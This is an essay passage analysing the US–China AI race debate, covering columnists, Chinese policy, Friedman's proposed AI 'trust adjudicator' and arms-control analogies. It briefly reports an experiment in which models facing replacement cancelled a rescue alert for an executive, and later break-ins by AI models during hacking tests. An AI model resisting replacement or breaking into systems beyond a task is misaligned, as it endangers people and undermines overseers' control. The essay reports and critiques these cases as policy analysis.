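In August 2025, The New York Times published *Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I.*, a guest essay by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Selina Xu, who researches Chinese AI. Schmidt and Xu (2025) worried that American companies were so fixed on AGI that they were alienating the public and neglecting what existing models could do. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were putting AI into the WeChat app, hospitals and electric cars, and Chinese farmers were competing to improve AI tools for the harvest.

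The essay cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence as evidence that AGI might be far off. More than three-quarters of the 475 respondents thought current approaches were unlikely to lead to a breakthrough. This half of the essay is less convincing now. Schmidt and Xu put AI's coding ability at the level of a junior developer, but fourteen months later Rendall and colleagues described AI coding agents as crucial to engineering AI itself. Schmidt's own emphasis had shifted before then. In *How the U.S. Can Lead*, a Time article published in December, Schmidt (2025) wrote of "multiple overlapping contests", put the one between the United States and China first, and warned that AGI could change the global balance of power.

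The Cipher Brief, a national security site, published a similar opinion essay in April 2026. It argues that the country that spreads AI through its economy first will gain the most economically, and that China is probably ahead. In war, too, the essay says, fielding AI systems quickly may matter more than training the most capable model, and it notes that the American military can take over a year to certify an AI system. An article in American Affairs criticises Americans for judging the competition by the measures they favour, such as benchmark scores and the size of data centres. China caught up with America in other industries by selling good enough products very cheaply, and the article predicts that it will do the same in AI.

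These writers still treat AI as a competition, but they define winning differently, and so their arguments support a different policy. A reader convinced by Chan might accept slower progress in exchange for safeguards, while one convinced by Schmidt and Xu might want America to hurry with deployment instead of research.

### What the figures measure

The Cipher Brief essay offers the most numbers, and three of them carry most of the weight.

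China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, or about 295,000 out of 542,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most industrial robots, though, are arms that weld or lift along a programmed path and need no modern AI. The figure therefore measures factory automation, in which China is clearly far ahead. It may also indicate where AI will be used later.

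*Electricity.* The claim that China adds more generating capacity each year than all other countries together also seems right, although most of the new capacity is wind and solar, which on average produce well below their maximum. But having plenty of electricity isn't evidence of China's goals. Chan calls power a major bottleneck for American data centres, and a country with plenty of it could train an AGI as easily as run delivery robots.

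The essay credits Alibaba's Qwen models with over 700 million downloads and more than 180,000 derivative models. A few months later, Leavy gave a download total over four times as high. Qwen may have grown that fast, or the two totals may measure different things. Either way, downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company's software may download the same model every day. Qwen is clearly popular with developers, but these totals don't show how many people rely on it.

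The essay also gives a misleading figure when it cites China's lead in 66 of the 74 technologies that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute tracks. It counts this lead among the foundations of deploying AI, but the institute ranks countries by their share of the most cited research papers. The ranking therefore shows which countries do influential research, not which ones use the results.

The contrast in everyday use is weaker than the columnists suggest. Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance, has more than 100 million daily users, roughly 7 percent of China's population. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Daily and weekly counts aren't directly comparable, but OpenAI has hardly neglected adoption while pursuing AGI.

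The Cipher Brief uses the business models of Chinese AI companies to argue that Chinese AI is a competitive market rather than a single state project. Zhipu earns over 60 percent of its revenue from installing AI for other companies, MiniMax earns about 70 percent from customers abroad, and DeepSeek gives its models away to attract researchers. The examples are reasonable evidence of a competitive market, but they don't show that the companies have modest aims, since American laboratories also fund their research by selling ordinary products.

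### Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper and the Chinese documents

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a University of Cambridge professor who works on AI risk, wrote the best-known academic version of the argument, *The Most Dangerous Fiction: The Rhetoric and Reality of the AI Race* (2025). The paper compares the Western story of a race for global dominance with how people in China talk about AI and develop it. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win", and he finds that only American companies and politicians describe the contest in those terms. The race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) repeats much of this conclusion.

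In September 2025 he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, published *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* in The Wire China. They found no AGI target set by China's top leaders and no sign of large state investment in a crash programme. They report that most influential policy advisers see current methods as a step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. The government instead promoted adoption through its AI+ Initiative, a plan to work AI into every industry, and through policies that increase the supply of computing power and data to small companies as well as large ones.

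Later documents mostly fit this argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from May 2026, reports that China's AI+ plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. An article by China's economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Chinese government also had not moved to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require.

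The evidence is less independent than the number of articles makes it look. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its writer produced with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and it quotes Chan. Rendall and colleagues, who also judge that China doesn't yet appear determined to race, cite Ó hÉigeartaigh for part of their case. A fairly small group of specialists is reading the same documents, so five articles by people in this group are not five separate confirmations, though their reading may well be correct.

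Ó hÉigeartaigh doesn't find the difference in goals reassuring. He asks whether mutually assured destruction would have worked if the nuclear powers had held vastly different ideas of what a nuclear weapon could do. Governments that disagree about the stakes of AI may find it harder to deter each other, and harder to reach an agreement or keep one. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, written the day before a Trump–Xi meeting, Rapley (2026) imagines Xi answering a request to slow down by saying that if the US thinks its AI is getting out of control, it should do something about it.

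Talk of a race could also start one. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it is already racing. That is plausible, and it means that evidence about Chinese intentions can go out of date.

### James's two gamblers

Harold James, an economic historian at Princeton, accepts that the two countries want AI for different reasons but thinks they are trapped in the same contest. A Singapore newspaper ran his essay in October 2026 as *人工智能大赌局* ("The great AI gamble"), and a news site in South Tyrol ran it in German.

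He writes that the United States is counting on AI to raise productivity enough for the economy to outgrow its national debt, because voters will accept neither higher taxes nor lower spending. The debt has passed $40 trillion, and interest costs more than $1 trillion a year. In China, he writes, the government needs machines to replace missing workers, as forecasters expect the population to fall from 1.4 billion in 2025 to 1.26 billion by 2050. Chan made much the same point about robots.

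Both bets could fail. Investors might lose faith in AI companies and set off the financial crisis AI was meant to prevent, and robots may prove bad at caring for old people. Project Syndicate's *Profiles in Weakness at the Trump-Xi Meeting* had suggested a year earlier that staking everything on AI was a sign of both leaders' desperation.

James worries most about a third bet, that only winning matters. He thinks Trump and Xi have confused the sensible idea that AI is useful with the belief that it gives whoever controls it almost absolute power. A leader who believes that safeguards could lose him such a contest will drop them. James compares this thinking to the old defence of Stalinism, that building a modern society was worth any amount of suffering.

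This is a useful correction to Chan, because two governments can end up in one race without sharing a goal if each fears what the other would do with success. But James has much better evidence for Trump than for Xi. Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins at superintelligence wins. For Xi, James cites a 2018 remark that AI would be a "lead goose" in the global competition over technology. Chinese officials use this image for an industry that pulls others forward, as a lead goose does its flock. Xi was certainly talking about competition, but the idea of almost absolute power is James's interpretation.

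### Chinese founders and officials on AGI

Statements by the people who run China's AI companies are the most direct evidence against the different-goals argument. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a believer and a sceptic, collects them. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Eddie Wu called it Alibaba's ultimate goal. Zhipu's founder spoke of research on superintelligence. MiniMax's chief executive compared the road to AGI to the Long March. The Cipher Brief essay presents several of these companies as ordinary businesses.

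Chan acknowledged to Douthat that Chinese founders sometimes sound like American ones. The usual reply is that Chinese companies spend far less. Alibaba promised about $52 billion for computing over three years, or some $17.5 billion a year, when Amazon alone had spent $77.8 billion in 2024. In the debate, the believer blames the shortage of chips. The sceptic answers that China added perhaps a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small, half-used data centres, so the real shortage is of investors who believe in AGI. This reply is good, but it concerns how much the companies could raise in early 2025, not what their founders want.

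The founders can pursue their ambition even if Beijing does not share it. In an interview published by the Center for Humane Technology, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that China's senior leaders can stop anything they dislike but mostly have no opinion on technical questions, such as which kind of model to build.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, challenges the contrast in a reply to Schmidt. It agrees that China is ahead in spreading AI through society and that American companies have focused too narrowly on language models. But it finds that the Chinese state also supports several approaches to AGI, including AI modelled on the brain and AI that learns by acting in the physical world. Some leading Chinese scientists expect the second of these to lead to AGI first. If they are right, the robots that Chan cites as an alternative to AGI are also a way of working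 towards it.

Official Chinese statements are harder to interpret. The Politburo first used the Chinese term for AGI in 2023, but the term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and the party's newspaper soon explained it as AI that can do many tasks. China's five-year plan of March 2026 says the country will "explore development paths" for it, which is a weak commitment. That November, an essay in the party journal Qiushi warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The Chinese government may still not be trying to build superintelligence, but it is now hard to argue that people in Beijing dismiss the idea as a Silicon Valley fantasy.

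Much of the confusion comes from comparing American companies with the Chinese government. Setting companies beside companies and governments beside governments gives a different picture:

| | Stated aim | What they have done |
|---|---|---|
| American companies | AGI, then superintelligence | Committed over $500 billion a year to AI investment |
| Chinese companies | AGI, according to several founders | Spent far less; released cheap and open-weight models |
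| US government | In 2025, a world that runs on American technology; by autumn 2026, winning at superintelligence | Limited chip sales to China, then partly relaxed the limits |
| Chinese government | AI throughout the economy | Promoted adoption and domestic chips |

American and Chinese AI companies say they want AGI, and differ mainly in how much they can spend. The two governments also looked fairly alike in 2025, since both talked mostly about getting their technology used. A commentary from the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation likewise says that neither the White House nor the Politburo believes in superintelligence the way AI executives do. Trump's speeches have since made that claim about the White House harder to defend. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers,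 and thinks almost nothing restrains either.

So the strong form of the argument, that China isn't interested in AGI, is wrong about its companies and doubtful about its scientists. The narrower claim, that nobody has produced good evidence of a Chinese state programme to reach AGI first, holds up much better. A columnist who says Beijing is racing to build AGI should provide that evidence. Its absence weakens the case for abandoning safeguards out of fear of such a programme. It doesn't show that the United States could stop for long without being passed, because Moonshot or DeepSeek might go ahead without instructions from anyone.

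ChinaTalk sided with the sceptic, but said it would reconsider if the tone of public statements changed while the government or big investors pooled resources. The tone has begun to change. The sign to watch for now is whether those scattered chips start moving into a few very large data centres.

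## The argument that AI is a danger the two countries share

Rivals that want different things from AI can still have a reason to cooperate if the same accident or attack could hurt them both. So the shared-danger argument doesn't depend on whether anyone in Beijing is trying to build AGI. It goes roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI can do serious damage far from the country that built it.
2. Neither the United States nor China can prevent that damage alone.
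3. They should therefore work together to prevent it, even while they compete.

Few people would dispute that a cyberattack can cross a border, or that a disease designed with AI could. The second claim needs more support. If the danger came mostly from American models, Washington could remove much of it by regulating American companies. Even if both claims are true, each government may prefer to leave the precautions to the other.

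Thomas Friedman, the foreign affairs columnist of The New York Times, made this argument in at least five columns between March 2025 and November 2026. Much of the columns' technical content comes from Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, whom Friedman calls his tutor. Mundie wrote a book about AI, *Genesis*, with Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt.

### Five columns in twenty months

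Friedman wrote the earliest of the five pieces while in Beijing. In the version published by the Oman Observer, *Create a global architecture of trust, governance over AI* (2025), he tells Trump and Xi to meet at once and to discuss AGI before tariffs or Taiwan. Mundie had told him that a superintelligent machine would probably arrive before the end of Trump's presidency. Friedman's most practical worry was that once every car, watch and toaster contains AI, neither country will trust the other's exports, and they will be left trading soybeans for soy sauce.

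The later columns kept the call for cooperation and changed much of the rest:

| Column | Threat | Remedy | Cold War comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | AGI that goes rogue or serves rogue users; trade that stops for lack of trust | Shared rules and moral reasoning built into AI systems | Soviet-American nuclear arms control |
| September 2025 | AI in every product, able to act on its own and available to criminals | An AI referee in every system, and a trading zone for countries that install it | Arms control talks, though Friedman thinks warheads were easier to control |
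| May 2026 | Small groups that use AI for cyberattacks | Two governments and seven companies control the models and build defences | Nixon and Mao against the Soviet Union |
| September 2026 | Rogue users, and AI with "a will of its own" | Joint defence of infrastructure, then agreed guardrails, and a slowdown until those exist | None; he recalls 9/11 and COVID-19 |
| November 2026 | Scammers, hackers and models out of control | Talks on regulation, which he expects around 2027; America rebuilds its leverage | None in the Global Times' account |

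The danger Friedman described in 2025 was mostly a prediction. By May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had models that they considered too good at hacking to release widely, so he described the threat more specifically. He also became less hopeful about cooperation, and in September 2026 he wrote that only a miracle would produce the deep collaboration he had been asking for. If the two governments can't agree on how to make AI safe, slowing its development is one of the few remedies left.

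### The trust adjudicator

Only *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, Friedman's September 2025 column, contains a detailed design. It starts from an idea he calls quadruple use. A hammer has two uses because its owner can help build a neighbour's house or smash it. A robot mower also has two while its owner decides whether it mows a lawn or tears one up. Once the robot can decide for itself, there are four cases, since the owner or the machine may choose, and either may choose well or badly. Ordinary law deals with bad choices by owners, and Friedman and Mundie want something that also deals with bad choices by machines.

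They propose a "trust adjudicator", a kind of referee that the United States, China and any country that joined them would put inside every AI system they build. It would check each action before the system carried it out, whether a person or the machine had suggested it. Mundie thinks only AI can do this, because people are too slow.

The referee would apply written law first. Every major economy forbids theft, fraud and murder. Neither country would have to adopt the other's laws. Where no law covers an action, the referee would turn to what Mundie calls doxa, a Greek word for a community's shared beliefs, such as honesty, fairness and respect for human life. Friedman learned not to lie from the story of George Washington and the cherry tree, and he suggests that fables could teach these beliefs to a machine in much the same way. Mundie and some colleagues had already used 200 fables from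 two countries to train a language model in simple moral reasoning. Mundie called the results promising, though the experiment was small.

To turn this idea into an agreement, Washington and Beijing would set up three working groups, as they might for arms control. One would work out how to fit the referee to different models, another would draft laws, and a third, made up of diplomats, would recruit other countries and plan defences against those that refused. The two governments would then announce a zone of trusted AI, and anyone who wanted to trade with it or connect to it would have to comply.

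### One decision, step by step

Friedman's example is an artificial hip, made in China, that uses AI to study how its owner walks and to adjust itself. If 20,000 Americans had one and the maker's server in Hangzhou requested their movement data, the referee in each hip would have to decide whether to send it.

The referee first checks written law. A US Justice Department rule that took effect in 2025 restricts the transfer of bulk health data on Americans to China. China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to help with the state's intelligence work, so the maker may have to hand over any data it holds. Friedman partly anticipates this conflict, since he wants every AI to follow the rules of its host country, regardless of where it was developed or is operated. For an artificial hip in Ohio, that means American law, so the referee blocks the transfer.

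But the server in Hangzhou is also an AI system with its own referee, and its host country is China, where the request may be lawful. The same exchange of data therefore falls under two countries' laws, which may give different answers, and the proposal has no rule for choosing between them. Common moral beliefs can't resolve the conflict, because the referee applies them only when there is no written law, and here there are two. Even if it did apply them, honesty and fairness wouldn't determine who may keep a record of how a pensioner in Ohio walks.

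If the hip sends the data anyway and its maker insists that the referee is working properly, someone has to examine the referee. If the Chinese company built it, Americans have no more reason to trust it than to trust the hip. If engineers from both countries built it, each government would want to inspect the whole design, and in doing so would learn how to get around it. Mundie's rule that only AI can regulate AI makes this harder, because it leaves open what regulates the referee.

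Inspecting an artificial hip at the border wouldn't be enough either, because the maker could later change its software with an update. Anyone who downloaded an open-weight model might also be able to remove the referee from it. Friedman compares AI to a nuclear bazooka that everyone can own, but exclusion from a trading zone wouldn't punish a terrorist who has no plans to export anything.

Governments would also want exemptions. A criminal who asks an AI to shut down a power station is breaking the law in both countries, so the referee's decision is easy. A Chinese military unit that asks an AI to shut down an American power station is breaking American law but following its own government's orders. Neither country is likely to install a referee that interferes with its own spies and soldiers.

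So the design in Friedman's column is much better suited to trade problems than to misuse. Companies that want to sell cars and medical devices have a reason to accept a common standard, and a standard for a few kinds of product, enforced by inspectors and penalties, might well be achievable. Friedman concedes that the full scheme may be impossible and asks anyone with a better idea to come forward.

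### From a common foe to a slowdown

The New York Times' May 2026 column, *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe*, leaves out the referee. Friedman argues that deterrence between the two countries had worked tolerably well because if China shut off the power in Washington, America could do the same in Beijing. Mundie compares this to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side could strike without being destroyed in return. But "two guys in a cave with a laptop" have no power grid to lose, so if AI lets them attack one, the threat of retaliation doesn't protect either country.

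This is the best argument in the five columns, and it explains why cooperation with China in particular might help. American companies can withhold their strongest hacking models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did that spring, but Chinese companies tend to publish theirs. If Barry's estimate of the lag in cyber skills is right, an ability that appeared in a restricted American model in April might appear in a free, downloadable model by the end of the year, and no American law could prevent that if the model came from a company in Hangzhou.

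The remedy is vaguer. Friedman wants the two governments to work with seven companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance. Mundie says the two countries must control the distribution of these systems and build defences. For China, that could mean a major concession, giving up the open releases that won its companies so many users. Joint defence also requires a concession, because a government that warns a rival about a flaw in software both countries use gives up the chance to spy through it.

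The comparison with Nixon and Mao hides these costs. In 1972 the common enemy was the Soviet Union, and neither leader had to restrain an important industry at home to oppose it. AI is something that both countries make, sell and hope to profit from. Others can also add to the list of common enemies. The Global Times commentary *Two common enemies of China and the US* endorsed Friedman's column and then named supporters of Taiwanese independence as the other enemy.

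Friedman published "It's Time to Cry Wolf Over AI" in the week of the Washington summit in September 2026, a few days after Thiessen's column against slowing down. He wrote that he would rather be the boy who cried wolf when no wolf came than be eaten by one. He will "stand down" when the two governments start working together to defend water systems, power grids and the internet. He will feel real relief only when they agree with their companies on guardrails that keep AI systems from causing cyber, biological, nuclear or financial disasters on their own. Until then, he places himself in the "slow-this-thing-down-until-we-are-sure-we-can-control-it camp".

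Friedman's slowdown is supposed to last until America and China reach an agreement, so it can't depend on that agreement, and it isn't clear who would slow down before then. The closest he comes to a mechanism is legal liability. He quotes Eric Beinhocker, who directs an economics institute at Oxford, as saying that a company should answer for the harm its AI agents do, and he welcomes a promise by Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, not to shield AI companies from lawsuits. He hopes China will do the same. If it doesn't, only American companies would slow down. Amodei tried to answer that objection by tying the length of a slowdown to the length of the American lead, but Friedman sets no such limit.

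Beinhocker answers the complaint that regulation kills innovation by pointing to airlines and drug companies, which grew large because rules gave people enough confidence to fly and take pills. That is a good reply to people who worry about the market for AI, but it doesn't help much with worries about China, because consumer confidence has little to do with which country trains the stronger model.

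Friedman wrote the November column after a trip through Beijing, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and other cities. In the version that ran in Uruguay, *El gran cambio que se viene en las relaciones USA-China*, Friedman (2026) predicts that in 2027 both countries will fully grasp how great an opportunity and threat AI is. Ding Gang, a senior editor at the People's Daily, summarises the column in the Global Times article *What is the real variable in China-US ties in the AI era?* By Ding's account, Friedman expects a "perfect AI storm" to force the two governments into talks on regulation, and wants America to prepare by governing seriously, planning further ahead and making products that compete on price. Ding objects that this is still advice on how to beat China. In September, Friedman had hoped that the two countries would act before a disaster, but he now seems to expect that they will act only after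 one.

### Mitchell, Harsanyi and the problem of one adviser

The most serious objection is about evidence. On 15 September 2025, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell published "Magical Thinking on AI", a reply to Friedman's columns, in *AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, she thinks he credits mysterious powers for abilities that come from human data and fairly simple mechanisms. She says that training data can explain two of his examples, AI teaching itself languages and chatbots pursuing hidden agendas.

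Mitchell's explanation of how AI learned languages is largely right. Friedman quotes Mundie as saying that developers one day discovered that their AI could translate, though nobody had programmed it to. In 2023 Google researchers searched the training data of PaLM, an earlier Google model, and found more than 30 million pairs of translated sentences, covering at least 44 languages. But they also found that such pairs mattered less as models grew larger. In 2025 Anthropic researchers who traced the inner workings of a Claude model found that it used some of the same internal features for an idea whether the prompt was in English, French or Chinese. So a model does seem to learn something more general than a list of translated phrases. Mundie says that the AI absorbed the languages "through exposure", which is fairly close to Mitchell's explanation. Friedman goes too far in claiming that such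 abilities appear spontaneously.

The example of hidden agendas comes from a 2025 Anthropic experiment. Researchers told leading models that an executive who was about to replace them lay unconscious in a room with too little oxygen. More than half of the models cancelled the rescue alert. Friedman takes this as a sign that AI systems are learning to scheme against people. But the researchers had built the scenario to force a harsh choice, and they said they had seen nothing like it in real use. That same summer, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised the field of AI scheming research for relying on anecdotes and lacking proper controls, and compared it to the experiments of the 1960s and 1970s that seemed to show apes learning language.

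Mitchell doesn't deny that chatbots misbehave, and had written a column about it for the journal Science two months earlier. The dispute is over why they do. The reason may not matter much to someone deciding whether to put an AI in charge of rescue alerts, because the alert is cancelled whether or not the model was imitating villains from novels.

The July 2026 break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models partly support Friedman's argument. They had real victims, so critics can no longer simply reply that such things happen only in invented stories. But the models were taking hacking tests at the time, and their behaviour looks more like excessive pursuit of a task than a secret plan to survive. That behaviour is still dangerous, and it would have been a better example for Friedman than the unconscious executive.

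Other critics object to Friedman's reliance on Mundie. The flyingpenguin blog post *Existential AI Threat Friedman Warns About is Craig Mundie* concerns another Friedman column, on Claude Mythos, which cited no other technical source. The post lists Mundie's failures, including Windows CE, WebTV and a supercomputer company that went bankrupt, and argues that a columnist who needs a tutor can judge only how confident the tutor sounds. Those failures prove little about whether Mundie is right about cyberattacks, but the point about judgement is stronger. Friedman's September 2026 column partly answers it by drawing on Beinhocker and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, though neither is an AI researcher. He could have quoted AI researchers such as Hinton, Hubinger and Amodei, who had all said by then that AI might escape human control, so the warning no longer depended on Mundie's word.

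The blogger also finds it contradictory to ask China for cooperation on AI while denying it chips. Governments have often sought cooperation from rivals while denying them technology. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union while Washington negotiated arms treaties with Moscow.

Another objection is that Friedman overrates China. In *China is not our peer*, a Washington Examiner piece tagged with Friedman's name, Harsanyi (2026) calls the idea that China is America's equal wishful or misguided, at least while America keeps a free and open economy. Even if that is true, the shared-danger argument largely stands, because it requires only that China can cause or suffer harm. A laboratory several months behind the leaders can still publish a model that helps hackers everywhere. Whether the countries are equals matters more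 when they negotiate limits. But if China is far behind, the United States can slow down for longer without losing its lead, so readers who accept Harsanyi's view have less reason to fear Friedman's remedy.

### Smaller proposals

Several specialists accept that the danger is shared but want something much more modest than a zone of trusted AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment offers the most complete version, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Each country would make its own systems safer to protect its own people, whatever the other does, and the two governments would meet mainly to exchange information.

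Sheehan thinks it would be most useful to exchange ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as finding new pathogens or evading an operator's control. This is delicate because a good test for an ability can hint at how to build it. He would weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he argues, America should want even its adversaries to use it. America could also learn from China, which has four years' experience of registering and testing models by law.

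Sheehan argues that American officials can't simply believe a Chinese official who says Beijing takes a risk seriously, but that after a few hours of detailed questions they can usually tell whether the other side has thought hard about it. He also opposes letting China trade promises about safety for looser chip controls, because he expects a government that tests its models only as a concession to do it badly. He would end the talks if that trade were all Beijing wanted.

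Sheehan repeated the theme in September with Julian Gewirtz, a China specialist who served in the Biden White House. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, say that the two countries have plenty to talk about, though neither is ready to slow down. Scott Singer, Sheehan's colleague at Carnegie, places himself between people who want full treaties and people who think China will cooperate only when it is desperate. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, also warns that a deal covering only what both sides can accept today may be out of date as soon as the technology changes.

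The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, wanted the governments' September dialogue to go further than Sheehan's plan, which doesn't address the pace of AI development. It didn't expect a treaty, but it urged the two sides to share their worries about losing control of AI and to start discussing how to moderate that pace.

Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs site Indeed, thinks the real danger is accelerationism, the belief that technology should advance as fast as possible. Like ChinaTalk, Hyams (2026) argues in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* that an American slowdown would probably slow China too. He also thinks China is far from catching up, since its companies own an estimated 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Hyams is also an advocate on this issue, as he sits on the board of a political fund that campaigns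 for AI guardrails.

Ferguson's call for arms control on the Cold War model is much more ambitious than any of these.

Whether the small proposals are enough depends on how much a country gives up by being cautious. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each country's AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that hits both countries, and that precautions cut this to 4 percent.

| Who takes precautions | Chance of at least one disaster |
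|---|---|
| Neither country | 19% |
| One country | 13.6% |
| Both countries | 7.8% |

A country that takes precautions alone lowers its own risk by 5.4 points. Suppose the precautions also put it behind its rival, and it considers that about as bad as 3 extra points of risk. Then it should take them whatever the rival does, and Sheehan's parallel approach works without a treaty. If each country considers falling behind as bad as 8 points of risk, neither will go first, although both would much prefer a risk of 7.8 percent to one of 19 percent. They then need an agreement and a way to verify it, because if getting ahead is worth the same 8 points, the benefit of secretly dropping precautions would outweigh the 5.8 points of added risk.

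Much of the dispute between columnists is about these two quantities. Thiessen thinks that falling behind would be close to permanent, and so would do enormous harm. People who doubt that AI is dangerous think the 10 percent should be close to zero. Sheehan implicitly assumes that most useful precautions require little sacrifice. That seems right for testing and protection against theft, but much less plausible for a slowdown of a year or two.

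*America First Meets Safety First*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that extra computing power brings diminishing returns, so the United States can't rely on scaling for ever. If so, the American advantage in chips will be worth less later, and Washington should seek cooperation while it still has that advantage.

### What arms control could count

Friedman, Hyams and Ferguson all appeal to the nuclear arms treaties, which worked as well as they did partly because missiles are large. In the SALT I agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, which were silos in the ground and tubes in submarines. Each country could count the other's by satellite. Both promised not to hide their launchers or interfere with the other's satellites, and neither had to admit inspectors.

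The 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range ground-launched missiles introduced inspections. Each side's inspectors watched the other destroy its missiles, and small teams lived for years beside one factory in each country to check what left it. The 1991 START treaty limited warheads. Warheads are hard to see from outside a missile, so the negotiators assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile and allowed inspectors to check the number.

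An AI model is a file. It gives off no heat, and anyone who has it can make a perfect copy in minutes. The same model can write software for a bank or attack the bank. Counting models would be pointless, because two governments could destroy a thousand copies in front of inspectors without knowing whether another copy remained.

The chips are easier to count. Chan argued that training a leading model takes so many of them that the project would be hard to hide, and only a few companies can make the best ones. But a count of chips doesn't show what they are computing. Inspectors would need access to the machines, the records of training runs and probably the staff to find that out. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators desks and badges is a little like the teams at the factory gates, but he proposes it for American companies. An evaluator who can see how a model works can also learn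 how to copy it.

SALT I froze launchers, which were easy to see, but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides fitted more warheads to their missiles and their totals rose steeply during the 1970s. A limit on chips would similarly push companies to develop algorithms that get more from each chip. The two governments would then have to agree every year on how far to lower the limit just to keep capability from rising.

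The two countries would also start from very unequal positions. SALT I let the Soviet Union keep more launchers than the United States, which accepted this because it had more bombers and more warheads per missile. The United States has perhaps sixteen times China's computing power, so it would have to give up most of its advantage to accept an equal limit. If the limit preserved the present ratio, China would have to accept permanent inferiority. Some trade might be possible, since China has more electricity and more factories, but nobody in this debate has worked one out.

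Friedman himself notes another difference, which is that governments owned the bombs, while private companies own the models. This matters less for the largest companies, because governments can control them when they want to. The Trump administration made Anthropic switch off Fable 5, and Sheehan has said that China's leaders can stop anything they dislike. But neither government can control a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The host of the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* suggests that the Non-Proliferation Treaty might become a template for AI talks in a few years. However, the treaty's inspectors track uranium and plutonium, which can't be copied the way a model can.

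Hyams writes that after the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949, America led "the single greatest global collaboration in human history" rather than publishing its designs and inviting private companies to build weapons as fast as they could. The contrast with open-weight AI is fair, but the collaboration was slow to limit weapons. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952 and had about 31,000 warheads by 1967, five years before SALT I. If AI follows that timetable, agreements to restrain it will come after the dangerous years.

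A closer precedent for AI may be the Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972. Biological research, like AI, uses ordinary civilian equipment and can take place in a small building. The convention bans germ weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous germ weapons programme for most of the next two decades. A treaty on superintelligence that nobody could verify might fail in the same way.

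The Cold War also produced measures that required no counting. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline, and in 1972 their navies agreed on rules to keep ships from colliding or provoking each other. The United States and China already have a rudimentary version for AI. The Sinica Podcast's *The Fever Broken — for Now* noted after the September summit that they had at least some way to notify each other of an AI incident.

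The best precedent for Sheehan's plan is the American decision to tell the Soviet Union about the general idea behind locks for nuclear weapons. American engineers developed these devices in the early 1960s to keep a weapon from working without the right code, and American officials wanted Soviet weapons to be safe from accidents and rogue officers too. Sharing the idea didn't help the Soviet Union build a better bomb. With AI, it is harder to share safety knowledge without also helping a rival build dangerous systems, because developers who test whether a model can design a pathogen may also learn how close they are to building one that can.

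## The dispute over whether superintelligence is close and dangerous

Treaties, shared safety tests and slowdowns all have drawbacks, and whether these are worth accepting depends on how dangerous advanced AI is and how soon it will arrive. Columnists often merge these two questions, but someone can expect superintelligence within two years and still think it will be harmless. Specialists had argued about both questions for years before two interviews in The New York Times brought the debate to a much wider audience in the spring of 2025.

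### Klein's interview with Buchanan

In March 2025 Ezra Klein, a liberal columnist at the paper, interviewed Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to President Biden, for an episode titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Klein began by saying that people in AI companies and in government kept telling him AGI would arrive within two or three years, much sooner than they used to expect. He said he thought they were right.

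Buchanan mostly agreed. He disliked the term AGI but expected systems that fit the term fairly soon, probably during Trump's presidency, and he wanted America to lead for national security reasons. Klein accepted the timeline but doubted that anyone had prepared for it. He pressed Buchanan on what the government would do if AI took over a lot of office work at once, and Buchanan offered no real plan.

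The title of Klein's piece overstates the evidence. Buchanan relied largely on a trend of improvement he had watched from the White House, which gave him reason to expect AGI but not to know it was coming. Klein's other informants are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because people at a few companies and agencies talk to one another. Still, the forecast has held up well. Eighteen months later, OpenAI was calling its latest model AGI, though whether it qualified depends on the definition.

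### Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo

Two months after Klein's episode, Ross Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly. The transcript circulates as *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Kokotajlo had just published "AI 2027", a scenario he wrote with several others, including Scott Alexander. It goes like this:

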